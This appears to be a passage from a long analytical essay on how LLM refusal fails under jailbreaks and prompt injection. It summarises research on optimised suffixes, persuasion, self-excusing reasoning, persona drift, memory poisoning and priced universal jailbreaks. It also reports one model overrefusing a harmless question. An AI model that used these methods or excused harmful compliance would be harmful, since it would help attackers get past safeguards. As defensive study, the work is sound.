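*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) suggests why the link is so fragile. The study followed the open model OLMo-3 through its training. The representations the model uses to judge right and wrong formed during pre-training and survived fine-tuning, whereas fine-tuning built the refusal direction largely from scratch. About three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral representations, and refusal responded mainly to a narrow signal of harm. Removing the refusal direction ended refusals on the study's test but barely changed the model's moral judgments. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its main causal test used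 42 pairs of requests on one model. In a less thorough comparison, Llama 3.1's refusals seemed to draw on broader moral content.

A probe can also find information that a model never uses. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* reports that its researchers withdrew their attempt to read refusal from activations, partly because the evidence was only correlational. Arditi and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for larger or proprietary models. Most of this work likewise provides little direct evidence about the flagship models that companies now sell.

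### Reasons and meaningless strings

Many jailbreaks are contextual reasoning attacks, which use text in the model's context to give it reasons, roles or circumstances that make compliance seem right. An attacker might claim a profession, describe an emergency, or set up a story in which the answer would be harmless. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a study of jailbreak detection, sorts persuasive jailbreaks into six groups, including appeals to evidence, authority, emotion and urgency.

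Other attacks use an optimised string of characters, which usually means nothing to a human reader. A computer search finds a string that makes refusal less likely, and the attacker adds it to the request. Sending it takes the same access as sending a story. The search is easier with access to some model's weights, though Arditi and colleagues note that it's unclear how well strings found on open models work on closed ones.

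The string changes the model's behaviour without offering an argument. Arditi and colleagues tested one such string on a small Qwen model with 128 harmful requests. A random string of the same length left the refusal signal high, while the optimised one reduced it to about the level of a harmless request. They then looked at eight attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier text to the place where the reply begins. With the string present, these heads drew on the string and much less on the request. They tested only one model and one string, but *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) later found the same pattern, which was strongest in strings that work on many different requests.

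Zhao and colleagues compared both kinds of attack, along with fixed templates, which are ready-made texts where an attacker inserts a request. They included only successful jailbreaks and used the harm signal to classify each request as harmful or harmless. The table shows the share still classified as harmful.

| Model | Optimised strings | Persuasion | Fixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 42% | 100% |
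| Llama 3 8B | 91% | 65% | 100% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 75% | 54% |

With optimised strings, the request nearly always still registered as harmful, but the model complied anyway. "Outweighed" doesn't quite describe this, because the string seems to cut the reply off from the request more than it competes with it. With persuasion, between a quarter and a little over half of the successful attempts, depending on the model, no longer registered as harmful, so the mechanism probably wasn't triggered in those cases. In the rest, the signal was still there and the model complied anyway. Both outcomes count as contextual reasoning attacks, so the category describes what the attacker sends and doesn't specify what happens inside the model. The exact percentages also depend on where Zhao and colleagues drew the line between harmful and harmless, which they say may not be the best place for it.

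Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier that reads the text, caught at least 97% of the successful strings but no more than 18% of the successful persuasion attempts. A detector built on the model's own harm signal did much better on persuasion, which is encouraging for tools like OpenAI's activation classifiers. But it missed every case in which the attacker's reasons had changed the signal itself, so the same persuasion can defeat both the model and a monitor that relies on that signal.

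### Two explanations from 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) gives the standard account of why safety training fails. One cause is competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions and to avoid refusing harmless requests, but also to refuse dangerous ones. An attacker can then write a request in which following the instructions and staying safe lead to different replies. The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model can understand a request in an unusual form that it never learned to refuse.

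The competing-objectives explanation has held up well. It predicts that a model will sometimes detect harm in a request and comply anyway, and researchers have since found many such cases. It also predicts that harmless-looking instructions can interfere with refusal even when nobody argues for compliance. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that a required answer format was enough to suppress refusal of questions about dangerous knowledge.

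The evidence for mismatched generalisation is harder to interpret. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests it by combining techniques that a model resists separately, on the theory that the combination falls outside what safety training covered. But when such an attack succeeds, the model may have failed to recognise the harm in an unusual request, or it may have recognised the harm and still not refused. Work by Zhao and colleagues suggests that the second failure is common.

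In the earlier case, Haiku was willing to answer at first and began to refuse only when its processing combined the topic of bombs with the fact that the user wanted to make one. Chen and Lindsey describe a new example in which Haiku refused a harmless question. When they slightly disguised the key word in a question about how to detect a bomb, Haiku refused to answer and wrongly implied that the user had asked how to build one. They speculate that disguised words resemble jailbreaks the model had learned to refuse in training, though they found no direct evidence of this. If they are right, safety training can generalise too far as well as not far enough.

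The two explanations can be understood as descriptions of how safety training leaves room for attacks, but they cannot be used to predict which prompt will work on which model.

### Erosion without an attacker

If refusal depends on context, it should sometimes fail even when nobody is attacking the model. The clearest examples come from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. These steps become part of the context, like any other text.

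Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied open models that had received extra training on harmless material in subjects such as mathematics or programming. Before that training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests, none of which contained tricks. Afterwards, they did so for 60% to 95%. In roughly 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, the written reasoning excused the request on grounds the user had not mentioned, for example that the user was a security professional testing a shop's defences. In more than 85% of these cases, the reasoning had also stated that the request was harmful or illegal.

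To test whether the model's excuses mattered, Yong and Bach took 102 cases and regenerated the excusing sentence until it no longer made an excuse, keeping the earlier text unchanged. The original sentences raised their internal measure of compliance by 3.1 points and lowered their measure of perceived harm by 2.9. The replacements changed neither by more than 0.2. So a sentence in the context can shift both measures, even when the model wrote it.

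Both the text and the extra training contributed to the behaviour in these cases, because the training had already altered the weights and made the models more compliant in general. Adding only 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training of one such model raised its refusal rate above 95%, though about 37% of its safe answers still came after reasoning that contained an excuse. An excuse is evidently not enough by itself to make a model comply, since a model with a stronger disposition to refuse can write one and still refuse.

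Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found a different pattern in similar models. They trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it throughout the chain of reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal rose and stayed high while the model reasoned, then dropped sharply in the last few fragments before the answer. Switching off a small set of attention heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. Models with better safety training showed little or no drop.

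This looks like a mechanism that was triggered and then outweighed at the end, whereas Yong and Bach found that the model's sense of harm faded as the excuses accumulated. Both results can be right, because Yin and colleagues measured refusal and Yong and Bach measured perceived harm. The plateau may also be lower than it appears. Yin and colleagues trained their probe on activations from the end of a text, so high scores in the middle may partly reflect reasoning that mentions danger rather than a settled tendency to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson's results for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open reasoning model, support the broader point that a model's own reasoning can move it towards or away from refusing.

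Ordinary conversation can have a similar effect without any retraining. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 characters and compared their activations with those recorded when the models behaved as their usual helpful selves. They used the difference to measure how close a model is to its default character. Models stayed close to it when answering coding and how-to questions, but moved away in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. The user was not attacking the model, so a threat model that begins by naming an attacker would leave this case out.

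"Refusal" is too narrow a word for safety behaviour when someone discloses suicidal thoughts, because a flat refusal may be a poor reply. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which studies replies to such disclosures, notes that research on refusal usually checks whether a model complies, not whether its reply is good.

Lu and colleagues reduced the drift by limiting how far activations could move along the axis they used, which cut harmful replies without a measured loss of ability. The same limit helped against jailbreaks that assign the model a role, which suggests that some deliberate attacks and some innocent conversations move the model in the same direction. Drift can also appear quickly. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier finding that Llama 2 70B moved noticeably from its assigned character within eight rounds of talking to itself.

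*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that nearly all replies were safe at the start, but only about 45% were by the eleventh turn. A classifier rated the simulated users' messages as safer as the conversations went on, yet the models' replies did not recover, which might suggest that the accumulated context caused the decline. The researchers caution that a message can look harmless and still pursue a harmful aim through hints and follow-up questions. Some of the decline may therefore be due to ordinary persuasion spread over many messages, so the evidence does not show that length alone weakens refusal.

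## What attackers with ordinary access achieve in tests

Outsiders can't inspect commercial flagship models, but they can attack them as customers and measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a model gives help it should have refused. In tests from 2026, attackers with ordinary access defeated the safety behaviour of some flagship models for a few hundred dollars or less. The best-defended models have become much harder to break.

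One failure may not help an attacker much, since someone who wants to build a weapon has many questions and needs answers to most of them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on two years of testing with most of the leading developers, Davies therefore separates one-off failures from universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful requests, so an attacker who finds one can keep using it.

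### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of four flagship models. The researchers began with 67 jailbreak techniques, most of which they had adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who tests systems by attacking them) chose another 500.

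They tried the combinations on 360 requests for dangerous help, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions that would be harmful no matter who asked them, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half openly stated a harmful aim.

A combination counted as universal in a domain if it worked on at least 75% of that domain's requests, or 54 of the 72. Testing every combination on every request was impractical, so the researchers tried each one on eight requests per domain and then on 24 others, dropping it if it failed on more than half at either stage. They ran only the remaining combinations on the full set. Three automated graders scored each reply for whether it complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. A reply counted as a success only if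 all three scores were high enough.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the red-teamer | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Skill made a large difference against the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the red-teamer's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with about 6% of the random ones. But the red-teamer did best in the same domains where random attacks did well, and so seems to have exploited known weaknesses more efficiently without finding new kinds.

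The conditions were nearly the same for all four models. FAR.AI tested Gemini two weeks before the others and capped its replies at a shorter length, and in the first round it ran Fable 5 and Sol at a lower reasoning setting. These differences are unlikely to explain the gap. Very few of Gemini's replies came close to the cap, and less reasoning generally makes a model easier to jailbreak. The timing may have helped Fable 5 a little, since Anthropic had added a classifier about two weeks earlier in response to a reported jailbreak. But FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks in the test for the previous Anthropic and OpenAI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

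A model could also do badly because it answers dangerous requests even when nobody attacks it. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, separates the two problems with a "resilience gap", the share of acceptable replies without an attack minus the share under attack from publicly known jailbreaks. A model that replies acceptably 98% of the time without an attack and 70% under attack has a gap of 28 percentage points. The gap is only informative alongside the share without an attack, because a model that answers every dangerous request has a gap of zero.

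FAR.AI made a similar check by sending each request ten times with no jailbreak. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini and Sol with one each, and Fable 5 with none. Since Grok and Gemini refuse nearly all these requests when asked plainly, the attacks cause their failures.

In the same check, FAR.AI recorded how often each provider's service rejected a plain request before the model had written anything. Fable 5's service did so every time. In biology, all four services rejected at least 80% of requests this way, and none of the four models had a universal jailbreak. In cyber, the services for Grok and Gemini rejected nothing at this stage, and both models had universal jailbreaks. This suggests that external safeguards provided much of the stronger models' protection. Rejection at this stage can't explain all of it, because Sol's service rejected almost no chemical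 requests in advance and Sol still had no universal jailbreak in chemistry.

The zeros may understate how often some attacks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini worked, especially in biology. When people checked a sample of the graders' decisions, they found that the graders had missed about 24% of real successes overall and 33% in biology. If that rate applied to every attack, even one that always worked in biology would score about 67% on average and miss the 75% bar. Missed successes can't fully explain the zeros, since the same scoring counted ten universal jailbreaks in biology on the older Grok 4.3. The zeros for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models look more reliable, because people found no missed successes in random samples of 100 replies each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

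A model with no universal jailbreaks may still fail often. An attack that worked on half the requests in a domain would not count as universal, though it might be enough for an attacker. FAR.AI's result and GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rate of only 59% in OpenAI's own cyber tests can both be right. OpenAI may have used stronger attacks, or tested the model without the filters that stopped most of FAR.AI's plain cyber requests.

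### How FAR.AI put a price on a jailbreak

FAR.AI calculated the average prices in the table by dividing the money it spent testing random combinations on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The implied total spending is about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what a careful attacker would expect to pay. This attacker takes combinations in random order and tries each on eight requests. If at least half succeed, the attacker continues to 103 requests, which is enough to be fairly confident that the combination clears the 75% bar. The expected cost is then:

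cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × duplication factor

Suppose one combination in ten passes the first screen. The attacker makes eight attempts on every combination and another 95 on a tenth of them, an average of 17.5 attempts per combination. If one combination in 50 is universal, finding one takes 50 × 17.5 = 875 attempts on average, which cost $175 at 20 cents each. The duplication factor is 1 when the successful combinations are distinct and rises when they are variants of a single idea, because the model then has fewer separate weaknesses to find.

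With this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain and excluding biology. Without the quick screen, it would cost $719 to $954 on Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini. FAR.AI's headline claim that both models broke for under $300 is true of the averages, but a careful attacker would pay more than that on Gemini. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar amounts because it stayed the same when the researchers varied the assumptions.

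*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, gives an even lower figure of $24 for cyber attacks on Grok 4.5. This seems to be another simple average, since the estimate for a careful attacker in that domain is $206. FAR.AI also claims in the statement that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain. The results don't support this, because a jailbreak counted towards the $58 average if it was universal in just one domain, and none was universal in biology.

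FAR.AI could only estimate a minimum cost for Fable 5 and Sol. If a universal jailbreak exists among combinations like these, an attacker using this method would probably have to spend more than about $14,000 to find it. The minimum is the same for both models, so it doesn't show which is harder to break, and $14,000 may not be enough to break either.

These prices cover only what the provider charges for processing text. They leave out the cost of obtaining FAR.AI's software, the attacker's time, and the cost of replacing accounts that the provider closes. A provider that quickly suspends customers who send hundreds of requests about explosives could make an attack much more expensive without making its model any better at refusing. The test also did not establish that the answers were correct, because the graders looked for specific and relevant detail, which wrong instructions can also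 contain.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

FAR.AI scripted every attack in advance, including the follow-up messages that some of them used, and never changed one in response to a model's reply. A real attacker reads a refusal and tries something else. Some programs do this automatically, querying a live model repeatedly and adjusting the attack as they go. Timm and colleagues left such methods out because of their cost, but acknowledge that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that defences that pass fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt.

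Fixed tests are still useful because they are cheap enough to run on every new model and use the same attacks each time. They are more informative when a model fails. If prepared attacks work reliably on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, an attacker who adapts should do at least as well. When a model passes, as Fable 5 and Sol did, the test shows only that these attacks don't work reliably, and a developer could achieve that by training against well-known techniques.

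The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long an expert who is free to adapt takes to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. For biological misuse, the later system took about 40 times as much expert time. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

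A 40-fold increase is large, but several hours is still a short time for one expert to spend on a reusable jailbreak. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Davies likewise reports that his team broke every frontier model it tried, although the work had become significantly harder. The 40-fold figure can't be read as a general rate of improvement, because it compares only two systems on one kind of misuse, and AISI found that protection varied between models and types of request.

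AISI's blog listed no second edition of the report by late October 2026. In February, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems of the time. FAR.AI left this method, among others, out of its test. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out later, so the technique may or may not work on them. If a program can search for jailbreaks, hours of expert time become a less useful measure of security, because the attacker's main expense may be the queries.

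Developers have also kept strengthening their defences. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol extends to longer exchanges, citing its own tests and attacks by internal and external testers. Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the best safeguards to more than a year of work on several layers of protection.

### One attempt and many

A success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Gray Swan, a company that runs contests in which people try to break AI models, also publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In early December 2026 the tracker covered 54 models for chemical misuse and 54 for biological misuse. For both, it reports the chance that a model's safeguards break "within one attempt", using attacks of one or more messages. The rates were 1.4% for chemical and 2.9% for biological misuse for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and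 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

These are low rates, but nothing obliges an attacker to stop after one attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts were independent, an attacker with a success rate of 1.4% per attempt would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 50 attempts. At 6.2%, it would take about 11. Real attempts aren't independent, so these numbers are only illustrations. An attacker who learns from each refusal could succeed sooner. But the model may refuse some requests under every attack while complying easily with others, so repeated attempts at some requests may achieve nothing.

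In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter of participants, broke any safeguards, and they averaged about 133 breaks each, so the average success rate describes few participants. The difference between participants may reflect persistence as well as skill, since some of those who never succeeded may have given up after a few messages. Success rates also varied by model, from 0.3% of attempts on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

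Attackers can also pursue one goal over several messages. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study for Cisco, tested 15 commercial models with 30,090 single messages and 6,986 attacks in which the attacker could adapt from one turn to the next. The table shows the attack success rate for six of the models.

| Model | Single message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
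| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look almost equally safe on single messages, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often over several turns. A company choosing between them on single-message results alone would miss this difference.

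Nova 2 Lite's lower attack success rate over several turns is odd, because an attacker with several turns can always use the first to send the best single message. The two tests must differ in more than the number of turns, probably in the requests and how attackers made them, so the increases for the other models can't be entirely due to conversation length either. Success depended more on the model than on the approach. Averaged over the 15 models, success rates for the five main multi-turn approaches ranged from about 20% to 30%, while the rates for any one approach differed by about 80 to 90 percentage points between the weakest and strongest models.

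Turning on reasoning roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast. In some open models, written reasoning had included excuses for complying, so reasoning evidently doesn't have the same effect in every model. Conley and Chang compared two settings on one model, and their study can't show why reasoning helped. Reasoning may also protect less than the figures suggest, because an attacker who buys direct access to a model can choose the weaker setting if the provider offers both. A customer using a bank's chat assistant can't do this, because the bank chooses the setting.

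### Which figures can be compared

The tests use different definitions of failure, so comparing their results directly can easily lead to false conclusions.

| Test | What it measures | How the attacker works | What the attacker asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | Number of attacks that work on at least 75% of a domain's requests, and the cost of finding one | Prepares attacks in advance | Help with weapons, explosives and cyber attacks |
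| Gray Swan's misuse benchmarks | Chance of a break within one attempt | Uses attacks of one or several messages | Help with chemical and biological weapons |
| Conley and Chang | Share of attacks that reach their goal | Sends single messages, or adapts over several turns | Many kinds of content, including hate speech and profanity |
| AISI | Expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak | Adapts freely | Help with biological misuse, in the 40-fold comparison |

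Results from different studies aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate in the Cisco study was 24.68% and Gray Swan's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical misuse was 1.4%, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's models became 18 times safer in between. Cisco chose its prompts partly because they were difficult, included much milder content, and did not set out to measure finished products with their own filters. AISI's hours can't be converted into FAR.AI's dollars either, because the hours measure a skilled person's work and the dollars measure spending on automated trial and error.

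Comparisons within one test are safer, and where two tests cover the same developers, their results largely agree. In both the Cisco and FAR.AI studies, models from Anthropic and OpenAI resisted attacks much better than those from Google and xAI, the developer of Grok. The researchers used different attacks and mostly different model versions, so neither ranking is likely to be an accident of method. Google's ranking may already be out of date, given Gemini 4 Neon's low rates, but settling that would require testing old and new Gemini models with the same attacks.

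Differences between developers matter because attackers can choose which model to target. Someone whom Fable 5 refuses can open an account with another developer, and in July 2026 that developer's model might have had universal jailbreaks in four of FAR.AI's five domains.

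## The argument that the two are different, and the objections to it

For a few hundred dollars, someone with an ordinary account can find a universal jailbreak for some flagship models without breaking into anything. The argument that this is a different kind of attack from system intrusion has four premises:

1. Threats deserve separate categories when they differ in what the attacker needs, what the attack changes and what defends against it.
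2. Intrusion crosses an authorisation boundary, and a contextual attack does not.
3. Intrusion can change a system for everyone who uses it, while a contextual attack normally lasts for one conversation.
4. Passwords, software patches and isolation stop intrusion, while training, classifiers and monitoring address contextual attacks.

The first premise sets out a three-part test, and each of the other premises states that the two kinds of attack pass one part. Together, the premises would show that the two kinds are distinct, but not that contextual attacks do less harm. Premises 2 and 3 are too strong as stated, but both can be repaired.

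### When the harm is the same

The route an attacker takes can seem irrelevant if the harm is the same. A hospital whose network has gone down gains little from learning whether the attacker got the exploit by stealing a model or by prompting one. Some security schemes do define attacks by their outcome. *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998) defines an attack as a series of steps taken to achieve an "unauthorized result", meaning one that the system's owner or administrator has not approved. This definition doesn't require a break-in, so a jailbreak can count as an attack. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks also ignores the route, rating a technique by what it gives an attacker and how easily others could find and use it.

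But people who have to prevent the next attack need to know the route, because attacks that cause the same harm can need different fixes. A provider that responds to a jailbreak by changing its passwords, for example, will not prevent another one. The objection shows that a classification should record the harm as well as the route.

A more awkward problem for premise 1 is that its test also separates types of intrusion from each other. RAND's 38 ways of getting closer to a model's weights include bribing staff and exploiting unpatched software. These differ in what the attacker needs and what defends against them, yet RAND treats both as ways to steal weights. The test therefore justifies recording the route of an attack, but it doesn't show that contextual attacks are different in kind from intrusion, because the difference may be no deeper than those between types of intrusion.

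### Attacks through a permitted form

SQL injection is the best-known objection to premise 2. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A shop's website might have a box where a customer types an order number, which the site's software pastes into a command telling the database to find that order. If the software does this carelessly, a visitor can type text that the database treats as part of the command, and get back every order the shop has taken. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that attackers can also use SQL injection to alter the whole database or run their own code on its server.

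Security engineers count what the visitor did as an exploit, and he plainly intruded, even though he used a form that the shop offers to everyone, sent only text and guessed no password. So if a jailbreak is not an intrusion, the reason can't be that it arrives through a permitted chat window.

SQL injection crosses the boundary around other customers' records. The shop let the visitor use the box to look up an order, but never let him read everyone's orders. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot through his own account normally does not receive anyone else's records. Premise 2 holds for this case as long as it is about what the attacker reaches, not how he got in.

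Miessler (2025), in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, argues that prompt injection and SQL injection have the same cause. In SQL injection, the database can't tell the programmer's instructions from the visitor's data, and a language model can't reliably tell instructions from data either. Miessler therefore thinks that anyone who calls SQL injection a vulnerability should call prompt injection one too. Gruss, whose firm found the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's assistant Copilot, made a similar comparison in Fortune (2025), saying that a basic kind of problem that had caused 20 or 30 years of trouble was happening again.

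The comparison works well for indirect prompt injection, where a third party places instructions in content that the model reads while working for someone else. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in his CV telling a recruiter's model to approve it. The recruiter supplied the CV as data, and the model treated part of it as an instruction. Most jailbreaks don't involve this confusion. A chatbot's user is entitled to give it instructions, and the model is right to treat his message as one. It fails by following an instruction that it should have refused. (A bank's chat assistant is an intermediate case, because its customers may give instructions but the bank's take priority.)

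David C also thinks the comparison misleads people about how to fix prompt injection. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so the database never treats that text as a command. He says SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites. A language model has no equivalent separation to enforce, and he doubts anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection in the same way.

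Premise 2 still needs correcting, because some contextual attacks reach things the attacker is not authorised to access. If a prompt gets the shop's assistant to print another customer's orders, the attacker has worked only through the model's context but has also crossed the authorisation boundary around those orders. The premise should claim only that a contextual attack can succeed without crossing such a boundary. A single attack can be both a contextual attack and an intrusion, because the first term describes only how the attack works, not whether it crosses a boundary.

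### Talking an employee round

Deceiving an employee doesn't require a break-in, but security models have included it for decades under the name "social engineering". Howard and Longstaff count it among an attacker's tools. An earlier list they review describes it as "talking your way into information that you should not have". That description nearly fits a jailbreak, so jailbreaks may seem to belong with intrusion too.

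But an attacker can deceive staff for different purposes. One caller might persuade a pharmacy assistant to read out the door code for the drug storeroom, then use it to break in. Another might persuade the assistant to hand over a restricted medicine at the counter, without ever entering the storeroom. The pharmacy would treat both as security failures and train its staff to resist both callers, but changing the door code would help only against the first. Most jailbreaks are like the second case. The comparison is a good reason to include jailbreaks in a threat model, but it doesn't make them intrusions.

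It also makes jailbreaks look easier to manage than they are. A human assistant who turns away a suspicious caller will probably remember him and may warn her colleagues. A model normally carries nothing over from a conversation in which it refused, so the attacker can start again in a new one unless the provider's monitoring detects the attempt. A story that fools one pharmacist may not fool the next, but a provider's customers mostly use copies of the same model, so a jailbreak that works for one customer is more likely to work for others.

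### How long the effect lasts

Many assistants now save notes about a user, such as a preferred writing style, and use them in later conversations. This stored memory is the basis for the clearest objection to premise 3, because text planted in it can remain after the conversation ends.

Microsoft's security researchers found companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages to advertise through readers' AI assistants. Clicking a button opened the reader's own assistant with a prefilled message that asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, the researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in links sent by e-mail. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. The researchers counted attempts and say that success varied between assistants and over time, so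 the figures don't show how many assistants changed their recommendations.

A planted note is still a contextual attack because it doesn't alter the weights and works only when the model reads it. It usually affects one person, who can find the note and delete it. But a similar instruction in a company's shared document library could affect every employee whose assistant reads that document. A contextual attack can last as long as its text remains somewhere the model will read it. Most are limited to one conversation, but that limit can't be part of the definition of a contextual attack in premise 3.

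Planted notes also make premise 2 less clear-cut, because an outsider who writes to a user's stored memory without permission has changed data in that user's account. This fits the definition of intrusion, even though the attack consists of a sentence and the victim clicked the button herself.

The effects of intrusion vary too. A thief who copies the weights changes nothing for other users, and someone with a stolen password may affect one account for a few hours. Premise 3 holds if we compare an intruder who replaces the public model with a user who talks the model into one bad answer, but many attacks fall between these two cases, so the premise adds little to the argument.

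### Whether the defences differ

Premise 4 divides the defences too neatly. Monitoring can catch both kinds of attacker. Isolation, which the premise treats as a defence against intrusion, is also one of the best protections for a model with tools. David C advises developers to use fixed rules outside the model to limit what the whole system can do, because some malicious text will always get through. If an assistant that reads strangers' e-mails can't send any, a hidden instruction can't make it forward the user's messages.

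Isolation helps much less when the answer itself is the harm. A chatbot has to give its replies to the user, so the developer can't keep them apart without closing the service. To defend against a jailbreak that produces weapon instructions, the developer has to rely mainly on training, classifiers, monitoring and account checks. Premise 4 comes closest to being true in this case.

Patching also differs between the two, though only by degree. A programmer can often remove a known flaw in a program. A developer who learns of a jailbreak can train the model against it or add a classifier, but a different wording may still work. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that in June 2026 the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. Such a proof shows that a successful prompt always exists, but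 an attacker still has to find it, which may take a lot of effort. Anthropic says that no software is free of vulnerabilities either, but adds that these are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

### Whether refusal was ever a security boundary

Someone could accept that the two kinds of attack differ and still deny that a jailbreak exploits a vulnerability. A security boundary is a limit that a vendor commits to enforcing, so any way across it is a flaw to fix. On this view, refusal is a trained tendency that varies with the wording of a request rather than a security boundary, so its failures are normal model behaviour.

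Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, defends a similar view of injected instructions. He estimates that in about 95% of cases the injected text is only the means of delivery, and the real flaw is what the application lets the model do afterwards. Suppose a stranger's e-mail tells an assistant to send him a summary of the user's inbox. Thacker would have the application ask the user before it sends any message, so the instruction would achieve little. This fix is good whatever his motive, but he does have a financial interest in the question. He earns rewards for finding flaws, and some companies reject reports of different flaws as duplicates because they all mention prompt injection.

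Microsoft draws a similar line in its severity ratings for AI vulnerabilities. It rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. Microsoft assesses harmful content separately and gives it no severity rating. It doesn't count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability. A TecnetOne blog post describes the disagreement this caused over Copilot. A researcher named Russell regarded any manipulation beyond the product's intended limits as a security concern, while Microsoft wanted to see a clear violation of a security boundary.

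Miessler replies that a weakness is still a vulnerability even if its owner has to accept it. In his example, the Pope's role requires him to walk among crowds, which makes him vulnerable. If his guards call this a vulnerability, they are more likely to look for ways to reduce it. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses a flaw because nobody can fix it. It is less effective against Thacker, who thinks most of these flaws can be fixed in the application.

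Thacker's own exception is more damaging to the view that refusal is not a boundary. He accepts that in about 5% of cases the injection is itself the vulnerability, and gives the example of a model that reads security logs and raises alerts. An attacker who plants text in the logs might cause the model to ignore a real threat, and restricting its tools would not help, because the model's only task is to judge the logs. A chatbot asked for weapon instructions is in much the same position, because the answer itself is the harm and the application has no later action to block. Thacker's argument therefore works well for assistants that send e-mail, but it does not excuse a failure to refuse.

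Developers also rely on safeguards when they decide which models are safe to release. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public only with strong safeguards, and kept Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for trusted partners. If a company releases a model because it expects a safeguard to hold, it is treating that safeguard as a boundary, regardless of its vulnerability policy. The US government seems to have taken the same view when it restricted Fable 5 over a jailbreak. Without breaking into Anthropic's systems, Amazon researchers had prompted the model into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code to demonstrate an exploit.

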